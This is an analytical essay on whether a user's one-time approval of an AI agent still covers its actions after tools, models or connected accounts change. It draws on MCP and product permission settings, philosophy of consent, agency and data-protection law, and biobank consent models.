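# Does one-time approval of an AI agent stay valid when the agent changes?

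## How people approve AI agents, and what changes afterwards

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or move money. Because those actions have effects outside the conversation, the companies that make agents usually include a step where a person gives permission. Often the person gives it once, before the agent starts work, and the agent doesn't ask again. This is called a one-time approval, and the actions it permits are its scope.

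Agents change after people approve them. Suppliers rewrite the agents' tools, AI companies replace the models, and users connect more accounts. Whether the first approval still covers what an agent does after these changes is partly a question about consent and partly one about computer security. Philosophers, lawyers and medical researchers have long studied consent.

### Tools and the protocol that lists them

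*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, defines an agent as a language model working together with non-AI components that call and execute external tools. A tool is a function that the model uses by outputting a request with the function's name and inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

The model's information about a tool comes from the tool definition, which is the name, description and list of inputs shown to the agent and to the person approving the tool. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one input, a city name or zip code. The definition does not contain the tool's code. A remote tool's code runs on the supplier's machines, and normally neither the model nor the person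 sees it.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. When MCP's maintainers announced the current version on 28 July 2026, they said their main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

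The protocol has three parties. The host is the application that the person uses, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server offers the tools. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back the current tool definitions, which the host shows to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result. The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and use them on its own.

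The list of tools a server offers can change, often for routine reasons. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, one contributor describes servers that show a login tool first and the user's own tools after login, and servers that add tools once they detect what sort of project is open. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the list may no longer differ from one connection to another, but it may still differ with the caller's credentials and change over time (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

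A client can learn of a change in two ways. Each list comes with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh (five minutes in the specification's example), and the client can fetch the list again when that period ends. The client can also subscribe to a notice of changes. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send this notice to clients that have not asked for it. The notice does not include what changed, so a client that needs to know has to fetch the new list and compare it with a copy of the old one. Some clients do not act on the notice. In the Cursor thread, for example, the complaint is that the editor did not act on it in the middle of a session.

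The overview of the previous version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) includes the principle that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and the maintainers' list of changes for July 2026 has no amendment to it. The principle is weaker than a formal requirement, because the specification gives words such as "must" their strict technical force only in capitals, and here the word is in lower case. The maintainers add that the protocol itself cannot enforce the principle. The current page on tools uses a capitalised SHOULD to recommend that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before sending them.

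The phrase "before invoking any tool" also doesn't specify whether the host must get consent before the first use or before every use. On one reading, consent given in January is enough for a call in June. The page on tools doesn't require a client to consult the user again when the list of tools changes, so a client may fetch the new definitions and pass them to the model without doing so.

The July version does let a server ask the user a question in the middle of a call. The server requests more input, and the client gets the user's answer and repeats the call with it attached. The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote a product head at the database company Supabase who wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The feature is useful, but the tool's supplier decides when to ask, and the supplier may be the one that changed the tool.

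### Forms of approval

The protocol leaves it to applications to ask for approval, so the forms of approval differ between products. ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, together use most of these forms.

The narrowest approval covers a single action. ChatGPT shows a card describing the app and the proposed action, and the user can choose "Allow once" (OpenAI, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). By default, Claude Code requires approval before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

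An approval can also last for a session. Claude Code users can approve file changes this way, according to Anthropic's documentation. Approval of a shell command can last much longer. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Anthropic offers that option only when the prompt can show the user everything it would allow.

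ChatGPT's equivalent is "Always allow", which OpenAI offers for some personal accounts but not to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. Another setting, "Allow low-risk actions", falls between single and permanent approval. The user approves the category, and OpenAI's software determines whether each action belongs in it.

Users can also write the rules themselves. Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules, and it checks the deny rules first. An allow rule for `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while one for `git *` lets it run every command of the version-control program Git. Rules for MCP tools match the tools' names. An allow rule for `mcp__github__get_*` covers every tool from the server named "github" whose name begins with "get_", including any the supplier adds later.

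In Claude Code's auto mode, the user no longer answers most approval prompts. Instead, a software classifier reviews each tool call before it runs and blocks any it flags as dangerous. Anthropic warns that the classifier may still let some risky actions through. The user has approved the classifier, which then reviews the individual actions on the user's behalf.

Connecting an account works differently from all of these. The user signs in to, say, Google Drive, reads the list of permissions that the agent requests, and accepts. As the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes, an authorization server then issues access tokens, which the client presents with its later requests. The connection determines what the agent can reach, while the prompts determine only when it asks. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that tightening the prompt settings does not remove any access,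 and that the user has to disconnect the account to do that. Access also tends to build up. The Agentic AI Foundation, which houses the protocol, expects agents to need further privileges during long tasks, and under the July version a client that requests more should keep the permissions it requested before.

### Five kinds of change

The supplier of a tool can edit its definition after someone has approved it, so the model works from a different text than the one the approver relied on. Software can catch such edits by keeping a copy of the approved definition. When an administrator approves an MCP server for a company's ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI stores a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs, according to its *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later edits take effect only after an administrator has reviewed them, with the differences marked. But nobody tells the administrator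 when there are edits to review. If the live tool differs too much from the snapshot, calls start to fail and users get an error message.

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. The supplier of `get_weather` could start storing every location people ask about, and the tool's name, description and input would still be accurate. Neither a snapshot of the definition nor a notice about the list of tools would reveal the change. This can also happen on the user's own machine. A prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers to stop asking about `npm test`, which runs whatever test script is set in the project's settings file. If someone edits that script, the approved command will run something different.

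An agent can gain new tools alongside the approved ones. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new versions of apps that people had already connected to ChatGPT. These versions added actions, some of which could write to the account as well as read it. Some of the new actions needed wider permissions from the provider, and OpenAI told administrators to review these and authorize them again where necessary. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of many apps can choose in advance to enable all new actions, which means approving actions that do not exist yet, or to enable only those that read, or none.

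An agent's model, or the standing instructions its developer gives it, can be replaced while its tools stay the same. Because the model decides which tool to call, when, and with what inputs, a new model can do different things with the same tools. Saved approvals mostly don't account for this. For example, a Claude Code rule that allows `npm test` specifies a command but not a model. Claude Code enforces the rule, rather than the model, so the permission still applies unchanged after the model is replaced.

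The fifth change is in the user's data or circumstances. A mailbox that held newsletters in winter may hold medical results by summer. A person may change jobs, or start using the agent for a family member's affairs. The user may also lose control over when the agent runs. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start the agent by sending an email. If an action in such a task needs approval, the task waits for it, unless an earlier approval already covers the action.

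### The email assistant

Suppose a person connects a mailbox to an assistant in January and gives it permission to read and sort email. The mail tool's definition covers reading messages and moving them between folders, and the person chooses not to be asked again.

By June the mail tool can also send mail. Its supplier added this ability by editing the existing tool's definition, so it is a change of the first kind. If the supplier had published a separate sending tool instead, that would have been an added tool. The effect on the person would be the same, but software may treat the two cases quite differently, because a permission attached to the old tool's name covers the edited tool but not a separate one.

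Meanwhile, the company behind the assistant has replaced the model twice, which is the fourth kind of change. In May the person also connected a payment account, which changed their circumstances and gave the assistant new tools. The person approved that connection, perhaps to ask about monthly spending. But the two approvals, months apart, together produced an assistant that can read invoices and pay them, and no one asked about that combination either time. The story doesn't include changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition, though the person would be unlikely to notice if it had occurred.

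| What the assistant does in June | What has changed since January |
|---|---|
| Moves a newsletter to a folder | The model, twice |
| Reads a bill and files it | The model, twice; the payment account is now within reach |
| Sends a reply to a client | The tool's definition; the model, twice |
| Pays a bill that came by email | New payment tools and a connected account; the model, twice |

Which of these June actions the January approval covers depends on whether we go by the saved setting or by the words the person agreed to. If the setting is "always allow" for the mail tool, the reply is sent unless another safeguard stops it. OpenAI, for example, lists sending an email and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review, and it requires a separate confirmation for each trade in financial assets, whatever the user has saved. The words the person agreed to were "read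 and sort", which do not include sending or paying. They do seem to include handling the newsletter and the bill, but the person never considered the model that now does this, and that model has access to a payment account when it handles the bill.

Asking the person again after every change would close the gap between the two answers if people kept reading the questions, but their attention tends to decline, which is known as approval fatigue. Whether the January approval is still valid therefore depends largely on what it permitted and on whether the changes are material, meaning that they could reasonably have altered the person's decision.

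## What an approval permits, and how it can stop applying

Consent makes it permissible for another person to do something that would otherwise wrong you. If you ask a secretary to open your letters, the secretary doesn't wrong you by opening them, though someone who did the same thing uninvited would. *The Scope of Consent* (Manson, 2018) describes this effect as a limited exception. The person who consents keeps their rights, but some people may now do some things that those rights otherwise rule out. Approving an AI agent's access to your own mailbox makes an exception of this sort, so we need to know how large the exception is and how long it lasts.

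### When consent is valid

Philosophers call consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the usual conditions are that the person consenting is competent to decide, decides voluntarily and has adequate information.

Competence depends on the decision being made. Manson gives the example of a woman with dementia who may be competent to let a neighbour into her house but not to decide about major surgery or large sums of money. Similarly, a person might be competent to approve an assistant that sorts newsletters but not one that pays bills.

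Manson holds that a signature given under threat of death permits nothing. He compares it to a forged theatre ticket, which is recognisably for one particular musical but is void. Milder pressure can also invalidate consent. Under European Union data-protection law, consent isn't free if an organisation bundles it with non-negotiable terms, or if one side has much more power, as an employer has over an employee, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board's short summary of its guidelines on consent. An employer that told its staff to connect their mailboxes to an assistant would therefore find it hard to rely on their clicks as valid consent.

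The information condition is harder to state, because patients often misunderstand what doctors tell them. If valid consent required them to understand all of it, malpractice would be widespread, as Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020). Some philosophers still hold that the person must understand the act's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007) treats consent as a form of communication and, on Dougherty's reading, requires one side to disclose these facts and the other to understand them. A more lenient view requires the person to grasp only a basic description of the act, provided that the other side took reasonable steps to disclose the rest.

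Dougherty starts instead from what the person seeking consent owes to the person giving it. In one case, a doctor removes a patient's prostate without telling him that this will make him sterile. The patient signed the consent form only because the doctor failed in a duty to tell him this, so the doctor can't use the signature to justify the operation. If the patient would have signed anyway, he could still complain of negligence, but the doctor's silence would not have invalidated his consent. Dougherty applies the same principle to a doctor who sedates a patient and then gets the patient's agreement to an operation.

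### What fixes the scope

When you consent, you permit a type of act rather than one exact event, so your consent is "open-but-bounded". Consent to surgery on your ear doesn't cover surgery on your foot. But when you lend someone a camera, Manson observes, it makes no difference which tie he wears to collect it, and you needn't know what photographs he will take. A request for five red apples lets the shopkeeper choose which red apples to bring, but not bring green ones. Manson and O'Neill likewise hold that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better.

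Nobody knows every fact about what they permit, so we need a way to tell which facts matter. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood, unaware that the syringe comes from Scotland. The clinician may still take the blood, and Manson shows that this can't be only because the patient would have agreed anyway. If a woman sleeps with a man who then pesters her for weeks, she did consent, even though she would have refused had she known. Drawing largely on the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, Manson argues that the facts that matter are those that make an act wrong without permission. The clinician needs permission to pierce the patient's skin, but not to use Scottish goods. If the patient forbids Scottish syringes, however, the clinician has to check where the syringe comes from.

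Measuring scope by material change has this problem too, because asking what could have altered the approver's decision is close to the explanation that Manson finds incomplete. For example, a rise in the assistant's price could alter the decision without giving the assistant anything new to do in the mailbox. Materiality is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask again than for measuring what the old approval covers.

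It isn't obvious whether replacing the model is more like changing the syringe or changing the clinician. Reading a message is the same type of act whichever model does it, and the January prompt probably didn't name one. But people also give consent to someone in particular, and letting one person into your home doesn't let in another.

Accounts of consent also differ on where to look for the boundary. Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021), which shares its title with Manson's chapter, compares three accounts. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates them with the question of whether a friend she allows to stay in her summer house may bring a dog.

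If intentions fix the scope, the dog may come as long as Woodard intended to release her friend from the duty not to bring it. Supporters of this view think consent matters because it lets us control our own boundaries, and that having to announce our decisions would add a burden. If communication fixes the scope, the friend must also have understood Woodard's intention. Supporters of this view argue that we don't really control what others do unless they act because of what we permitted.

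Dougherty rejects both accounts and holds that the friend may bring the dog if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that Woodard meant to allow it. That evidence includes custom, past conversations, Woodard's known preferences and anything the friend had a duty to find out, perhaps simply by asking. How much evidence is required depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. The main argument for this account is that consent matters because the person who receives it can use it to justify their behaviour to the person who gave it. Dougherty also uses cases of mistake against the other two accounts, which both require an intention to permit the act. If Woodard invites the dog while picturing a golden retriever, the friend may surely bring her actual dog, a Labrador, even though Woodard never intended to allow a Labrador.

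The three accounts agree about most of what the email assistant does in June. In January the person meant to permit reading and sorting and communicated that much, and the tool definition supports the same interpretation, so sending is outside the scope on every account. The accounts disagree when what a person meant to permit differs from what they clicked to approve. Suppose someone took "reading messages" to mean reading only the subject lines. The assistant then oversteps by opening a message if intentions fix the scope, but not if evidence does.

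Woodard objects that Dougherty's account is hard to use because the two sides will often disagree about which evidence is relevant. He adds that it may confuse what a person permitted with what it was reasonable to believe they permitted. I think these difficulties are smaller with software than with house guests. The company writes the prompt and can keep a copy, and the EDPB already makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they obtained valid consent. A company can also learn its users' intentions only through evidence. The most workable measure of what a one-time approval permits is therefore what both sides could reasonably have understood from the prompt and its context.

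Unspoken conditions are harder. Suppose the patient has a phobia of Scottish things and doesn't mention it. If consent is a matter of what she intends, the clinician wrongs her by using the syringe, though he may not be to blame. If consent requires an outward act, as a promise does, he doesn't wrong her, because she could have spoken up. Manson leaves this dispute open. But the second answer assumes that she had the chance to speak, and a prompt with two buttons gives the user no way to state a condition. Manson accepts that a researcher with plenty of willing donors may ask them to consent or refuse without negotiating terms. A software company with millions of users can presumably do the same, but it then has less excuse for treating a click as broad permission.

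### Four ways an approval can fail

When an approval doesn't cover what an agent has done, the reason determines how much of the agent's past conduct lacked permission and whether asking the approver a new question would help.

**The approval was never valid.** If the mailbox belonged to the person's employer, the person may have had no power to give an outside company access to it. Manson describes a similar case, in which a co-owner lends out an item without knowing that the other owner has sold it. On Dougherty's principle, the January approval would also be invalid if the company behind the assistant knew that a sending feature was coming, had a duty to say so and didn't, and the person would have refused if told. In either case, everything the assistant did from January onwards, including the sorting, would have lacked permission, and asking in June would not change that for the earlier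 months. Nothing in the email story suggests either fault.

**The action is outside the scope.** The reply to the client and the payment of the bill are examples. The January approval still holds, and the assistant may keep sorting newsletters. A saved "always allow" setting may let the assistant send the reply, but it doesn't widen what the person agreed to.

**An approval can lapse without anyone withdrawing it.** Manson asks whether a man who requests a kiss, hears an enthusiastic yes and leaves the room may still claim the kiss after a trip round the block, a forty-minute bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. Nobody mentioned a time limit, but people share enough background knowledge to infer one. Permission to sort email normally lasts much longer than permission for a kiss, so the five months from January to June shouldn't end it. A change in the person's circumstances might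 end it, such as the assistant now having access to the payment account when it reads a bill. The case for a lapse would be stronger if the mailbox had also begun to receive medical results.

**The person has withdrawn it.** European guidance requires organisations to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it and to stop the processing afterwards, though what they did before the withdrawal remains lawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's refusal of an intervention often counts even when the patient lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent. So a person who is wrong about what the assistant does can still stop it by withdrawing approval. The person in the email story hasn't withdrawn anything. If they disconnected the mailbox in July, the June sorting would remain permitted and the June reply would still be outside the approval's scope.

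### Two legal rules on changed circumstances

A lapse is the hardest of these failures to recognise because nobody announces it. American agency law and European data-protection law both have wording that covers it.

In agency law, an agent is a person, such as a broker, who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The American Law Institute, a private body, sets out the American rules in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 3.09, an agent's actual authority ends either as agreed with the principal or once circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent".

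The word "should" makes the test objective, so an agent cannot keep its authority by refusing to consider the question. Under the words "would assent", the agent must consider what the principal would want now, so authority can end before the principal has heard of the change. But the threshold is fairly high, because the agent must have grounds to conclude that the principal would refuse. A change is material if it merely could alter the principal's decision, so many material changes would leave authority in place under section 3.09, even where a careful agent would ask the principal. A change that the agent had no way of discovering seems not to end authority at all.

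Section 2.01 also requires the agent to reasonably believe "at the time of taking action" that the principal wishes the action, given what the principal has conveyed. The permission given in January is thus the source of the authority, but the agent must still be able to reasonably believe in June that the principal wishes the action. A human assistant might be told to read and sort the post, then later be given access to a bank account to answer questions about spending. The assistant would reasonably go on sorting the post, but could hardly believe that they may now pay whatever bills arrive.

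The American Law Institute's Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act. So these rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy, or through the company behind it if that company is acting for the user. Even after the assistant's actual authority ends, the user may be bound by what it agreed with a client if the client reasonably believes, because of something the user conveyed, that the assistant still has authority. The Restatement calls this apparent authority.

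The European rule concerns consent to the use of personal data. The EDPB's Guidelines 05/2020 set no time limit on consent. How long it lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and the person's expectations. If the processing operations "change or evolve considerably", the original consent "is no longer valid" and the organisation must obtain new consent. This is still the board's position, since its May 2026 summary refers readers to the full guidelines.

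The guidelines also contain a second test, based on purpose. Asking once can be enough in principle, but an organisation needs new and specific consent if its purposes change or it adds another. Even a small new purpose therefore needs its own consent, whereas a change in operations needs new consent only if it is considerable. Writing to clients on the person's behalf is arguably a new purpose for an assistant that had permission to sort. Replacing the model doesn't change the purpose, so the need for new consent depends on whether the operations have changed "considerably", and the guidelines don't give a measure of that.

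The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the assistant begins to keep copies of every message to learn how the person likes things filed, and the person would welcome this. Under section 3.09, the approval does not lapse, because the person would still assent. Under the European guidelines, the original consent may well have ended, because the test is how much the processing has changed. But the European rule applies only where a company relies on consent. EU law also allows companies to use personal data on other grounds, such as performing a contract, although a company may not silently switch to one of them after a person withdraws consent.

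### The main argument

The case against relying on an old approval can be set out in four steps:

1. An approval permits only the actions within its scope.
2. What the two sides could reasonably have understood at the time fixes the scope.
3. Some later changes let the agent take actions outside that understanding.
4. So the approval doesn't license those actions, though the rest of it stands.

By definition, an approval permits only what is within its scope. But an action outside that scope may be permissible for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, allows for possible exceptions when an intervention is trivial or when third parties are in severe danger. If the assistant sent a warning that stopped a fraud against someone else, the warning might be justified, though not by the January approval. In this argument, "unlicensed" means only that the approval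 doesn't justify the action.

The claim that scope depends on the understanding at the time is more open to dispute. People who think intentions fix the scope would amend it, though this rarely changes the result for the email assistant. A better objection is that people clarify, negotiate and expand consent as they go, as Manson stresses. If the assistant shows the person a draft reply in June and the person tells it to go ahead, they have permitted that reply, whatever they understood in January. The claim should therefore allow for later acts of permission, but not for silence, because someone who hasn't noticed that the tool can now send mail hasn't permitted anything new. The EDPB also refuses to treat silence or inactivity as consent.

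For an action to be new enough to fall outside an approval, the change to the agent has to introduce a type of act that needs its own permission. Sending a message in someone's name is one such act, since it can commit them to things and reveal their affairs, and spending their money is another. Correcting a spelling mistake in the tool definition introduces no such act. The Scottish syringe example rules out treating any difference as enough. Every action in June differs in some way from every action in January, so under that standard no approval would outlast its first use.

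A reasonable person expects software updates, and one that sorts newsletters more accurately is surely within what the user approved in January. A supplier might argue that the user also agreed to new features, since everyone knows software gains them. But a general expectation of updates is poor evidence that the user agreed to the June update, which made the mail tool do something of a different kind. Manson describes a principle of ordinary communication by which anyone who departs from the shared background ought to make that known, and in June the supplier knew about the change while the user didn't.

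I am least sure of the last step, that the rest of the approval stands. It is true in simple cases. A person can make an exception to one of their rights without affecting the others, and handling newsletters is no riskier because the tool can now send messages. But the parts of an approval can depend on each other. In January the assistant could read a confidential message and only move it to a folder, but in June it can also pass the message on. Reading is still the same type of act, yet the person may have accepted it partly because the assistant couldn't send anything out. So the old permission is safe only for actions whose risks the change hasn't affected. Taken literally, the European wording goes further, since a considerable change ends the whole of the original consent.

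### Approving "whatever it becomes"

Someone could accept the whole argument and still say that they approved the assistant, whatever it becomes. No later change would then fall outside the original understanding.

People do make commitments like this. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of marriage, which is a commitment to an uncertain future, and asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant. Neither makes a person less autonomous in any troubling way. Dougherty adds that it seems possible to consent to a surprise without understanding even the basic nature of what will happen. American agency law also allows some choices of this kind. An agent seeking consent to otherwise disloyal conduct must disclose the material facts, unless the principal has made clear that they don't want to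 know them. A principal can also state in writing that an agent's authority will continue after the principal loses the capacity to grant it.

So a person can approve future changes without knowing what they will be, but the person with the email assistant probably didn't. Choosing "Always allow" tells the software how often to ask, and it is a poor guide to what the person thinks the tool may turn into. Sheehan and colleagues themselves require that people understand the nature of a broad choice and what is at stake in it. They add that someone who delegates a choice needs different information, about the values and goals by which the other party will choose. A diner knows these things about a friend, but the owner of the mailbox may never have heard of the company that supplies the mail tool and decides what it becomes. The ChatGPT administrators who enable all of an app's new actions in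 advance come closer to approving unknown changes, but they too may know little about how the supplier will choose.

Open approvals also have limits. A woman who agrees to a birthday surprise hasn't agreed to surgery. Under the Restatement, advance consent to otherwise disloyal conduct must concern a specific act or a specified type of act that "could reasonably be expected to occur in the ordinary course" of the relationship. The EDPB considers "improving user experience" too vague to be a valid purpose. An approval of anything at all would fail both tests. The person also can't normally give up the power to change their mind, since a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to, except in special cases such as a power given as security.

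The remaining option is a broad approval whose limits can be described. Biobanks ask for something like this, called broad consent, and regulators of some products approve planned changes in advance. If a person knowingly gives such an approval, it covers more of the agent's future actions. But a narrow approval doesn't become broad just because the person could have given a broad one.

### People other than the user

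A mailbox is full of messages from other people, and the user's approval doesn't count as theirs. Manson explains that the power to consent typically lets a person make exceptions to duties that others owe them. Parents can consent for their young children, but not for anyone else's. The user can therefore waive their own objection to an assistant reading their mail, but not a client's claim to confidentiality or a friend's claim not to have their medical news passed to strangers.

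A user can't approve what isn't theirs to permit, however well informed or enthusiastic they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who refuses to wait in line and demands the next available organ for transplant. The demand may be fully voluntary, but the patient has no right to the organ, which is designated for someone ahead of them on the list. Under data-protection law, consent likewise has to come from the individual whose data it is, through a clear affirmative action, so the owner of a mailbox can't consent for everyone who has written to them. A company that uses the senders' data needs some other lawful ground.

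In agency law, giving someone authority tends to increase what the principal owes to others. An employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, so a person harmed by an employee can also make a claim against the employer. The employer's permission does not reduce that person's claim.

The limit matters particularly when an administrator approves a tool for a whole company. Manson contrasts the consent people give over their own affairs, which they can give on a whim, with official permissions such as the approval of a new building. An official's power to give permission comes from their role, and they have to apply criteria. An administrator who approves a mail tool for five hundred employees is in much the same position. They can approve the tool on the company's behalf if they have good reasons, but their approval isn't the employees' own consent,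 let alone that of the people who write to those employees.

Whether an agent acts legitimately therefore depends on more than its user's approval. Suppose the person with the email assistant had given fresh, well-informed permission to send replies, and the reply in June disclosed one client's plans to another. The approval would cover the reply, but the reply would still wrong the first client. Asking the user again would not help, because the agent needs that client's permission.

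## Broad, dynamic and meta-consent in biobanks

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records so that researchers can use them in many studies over many years. UK Biobank, for example, set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69. Donors give their samples once, before anyone has planned most of the research that will use them. Since the 1990s, biobanks have therefore had to work out how much future research a one-time approval can cover.

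Medical research already had a standard procedure, study-specific consent, in which researchers explain one study and ask permission for that study alone. This works for a drug trial, but a biobank may use the same samples in dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, as Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019). Contacting every donor each time takes money away from research. If some donors don't reply, those who remain may not be typical of the whole group, which can bias the results.

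Biobanks also change in ways that no early consent form described. Sheehan and colleagues list several unexpected developments, including whole-genome sequencing of stored samples and drug company investment in research that began with public money. Both were material changes, because either could reasonably have altered a donor's decision.

### The models of consent

Broad consent is a single consent to a described range of future uses, with oversight and a right to withdraw, whereas blanket consent permits any research. Dutch ethics boards generally refuse blanket consent and require biobanks to tie consent to a particular research area, with continuing oversight, according to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking* (2015).

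"Dynamic consent" can mean a website or app where donors read about new studies, change their preferences and withdraw. It can also mean a rule that every new study needs the donor's own consent, obtained through such software. A biobank could adopt the software and still rely on broad consent. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, criticise only the rule. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, call the rule "dynamic specific consent".

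Meta-consent lets donors choose when researchers must ask for their consent, and for what. A donor might permit all publicly funded research, require a request each time a company wants their data, and refuse research abroad.

| Model | What the donor decides at the start | What happens when a new study begins |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | Whether to join one study | Researchers ask again |
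| Broad consent | Whether to permit certain kinds of research | Reviewers check that the study is within the permitted range |
| Dynamic consent, strict form | Whether to join the platform | The platform asks the donor |
| Meta-consent | Which kinds of research need a separate request | It depends on the donor's earlier choice |

### The case for dynamic consent

In an earlier article also called *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues argue that a paper form ties consent to the day of signing, although people go on making choices throughout their lives. They take respect for persons to mean giving people as much control over their information and samples as is reasonably achievable. On this view, biobanks should offer donors more control as technology makes it easier to do so. For example, a request that was once too expensive to post to every donor may now be easy to send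 to their phones.

Kaye and colleagues' design also uses software to attach each donor's preferences to the donor's data and samples in encrypted form, so a laboratory that later receives the data or samples also receives the limits on their use. Donors can refuse a single study, while many biobanks only let people withdraw entirely. Kaye and colleagues expect that donors with this finer choice will be less likely to leave. When a new study falls outside the original consent, the biobank can ask the donors. Without a way to ask them, an ethics committee often has to decide on their behalf.

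*Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) adds an example of broad consent failing. The Swedish biobank LifeGene had collected broad consent from many participants when the country's data regulator temporarily suspended its activities. The regulator considered that the consent didn't describe the research as forthcoming rules would require. LifeGene could have used a dynamic consent platform to ask its participants for whatever consent the new rules required, though the platform wouldn't have prevented the suspension.

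Most of the benefits that Kaye and colleagues described in 2014 were predictions, and the researchers postponed a detailed comparison of costs and benefits until more biobanks had tried the system.

### The case for broad consent

One obvious objection to strict dynamic consent is that it gives donors too much work. The Ethics Blog (2013), from Uppsala University, describes hundreds of thousands of people spending the rest of their lives making decisions about samples they gave decades ago, while researchers come and go as they please. The post discusses *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013), in which Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg also argue that dynamic consent may lead people to mistake research for treatment, and that it shifts the ethical review of projects to individuals. They conclude that broad consent is a good solution for long-running biobanks, though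 it could adopt some of dynamic consent's ways of communicating.

Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that once a biobank has a sample, the main risk to the donor is a leak of personal information. That risk depends on how the biobank stores and shares data, whereas the risk in a drug trial comes from the particular study. A biobank donor who reads about one more study therefore learns little about the risk. A single careful conversation at enrolment can explain it better, and staff can check that nobody is pressuring the donor, which they can't do when the donor answers from a phone at home.

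Wiertz and Boldt accept this account of the risk but object that self-determination involves more than avoiding harm, because people also care about which research they support. Mikkelsen and colleagues partly answer this objection. They admit that ordinary broad consent protects donors' values poorly and that donors may forget they took part. They therefore want broad consent to be "deep", which requires two additions.

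One addition is a separate review of each new study, solely to decide whether it falls within what donors agreed to. To make this possible, the original consent must set out the biobank's core values and any kinds of research it excludes. The other addition is regular information, perhaps once a year, about recent and planned work. Under the consent form, consent would be valid only if the biobank provided this information. Mikkelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict scope will block some studies donors would have approved, and that reviewers will sometimes misjudge what a donor would accept.

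Sheehan and colleagues defend broad consent by asking who should set the terms of a choice. An airline passenger decides whether to board but not where the plane goes, because safety and efficiency depend on a fixed plan. A customer in a sandwich shop picks every filling, because the customer knows best what they want to eat. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like the flight, because it requires expertise and future patients suffer if donors keep changing the terms. They conclude that researchers and the bodies that govern them should set the terms, and donors should decide whether to accept.

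### Informing people without asking them each time

Bruns and Winkler set practical difficulties aside and ask whether consent to each study would be morally better than broad consent. They examine two arguments that it would be, one based on information and one on control, and reject both.

According to the argument from information, donors who give broad consent know too little about future studies for their consent to be valid. Bruns and Winkler reply that a biobank would then have to refuse broad consent even from people who want to give it, and dynamic consent would become mandatory for donors. They cite a study of German cancer patients in which most participants preferred broad consent and study-specific consent had the lowest acceptance of any model. A defender of the argument might say instead that some donors want more information than others, but that supports meta-consent, which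 lets each donor choose how to consent.

Bruns and Winkler's most useful distinction is between informing people and asking them. A biobank can tell donors about every study and let anyone who objects withdraw, which they call "dynamically informed, broad consent". They also doubt that more information always improves understanding, since people in clinical trials often can't report what researchers told them beforehand. Frequent notices may make it harder to spot the one that matters.

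One argument for dynamic consent is that donors who decide about each study have more control over their data. Bruns and Winkler answer that respecting autonomy doesn't mean acting on every choice, because only some choices reflect a person's considered values. They imagine a donor, Melvin, who allows study A to use his genetic data but rejects study B. He may have decided on a whim, pressed "Reject" by accident, or reacted unconsciously to the names of the lead researchers, a man for study A and a woman for study B. Strict dynamic consent would require the biobank to act on his choice whatever the reason. Even if Melvin deliberately wanted to keep his data from female researchers, Bruns and Winkler see no moral obligation to limit its use in that way.

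Bruns and Winkler also consider the milder claim that at least some of the extra choices would be valuable. For example, a member of a minority that has suffered genetic discrimination might have good reason to restrict genetic research. But they expect that platforms would more often offer a choice between studies that differ only in minor details. They add that a problem such as the neglect of women's health calls for a change in research as a whole, while consent gives people authority only over their own affairs.

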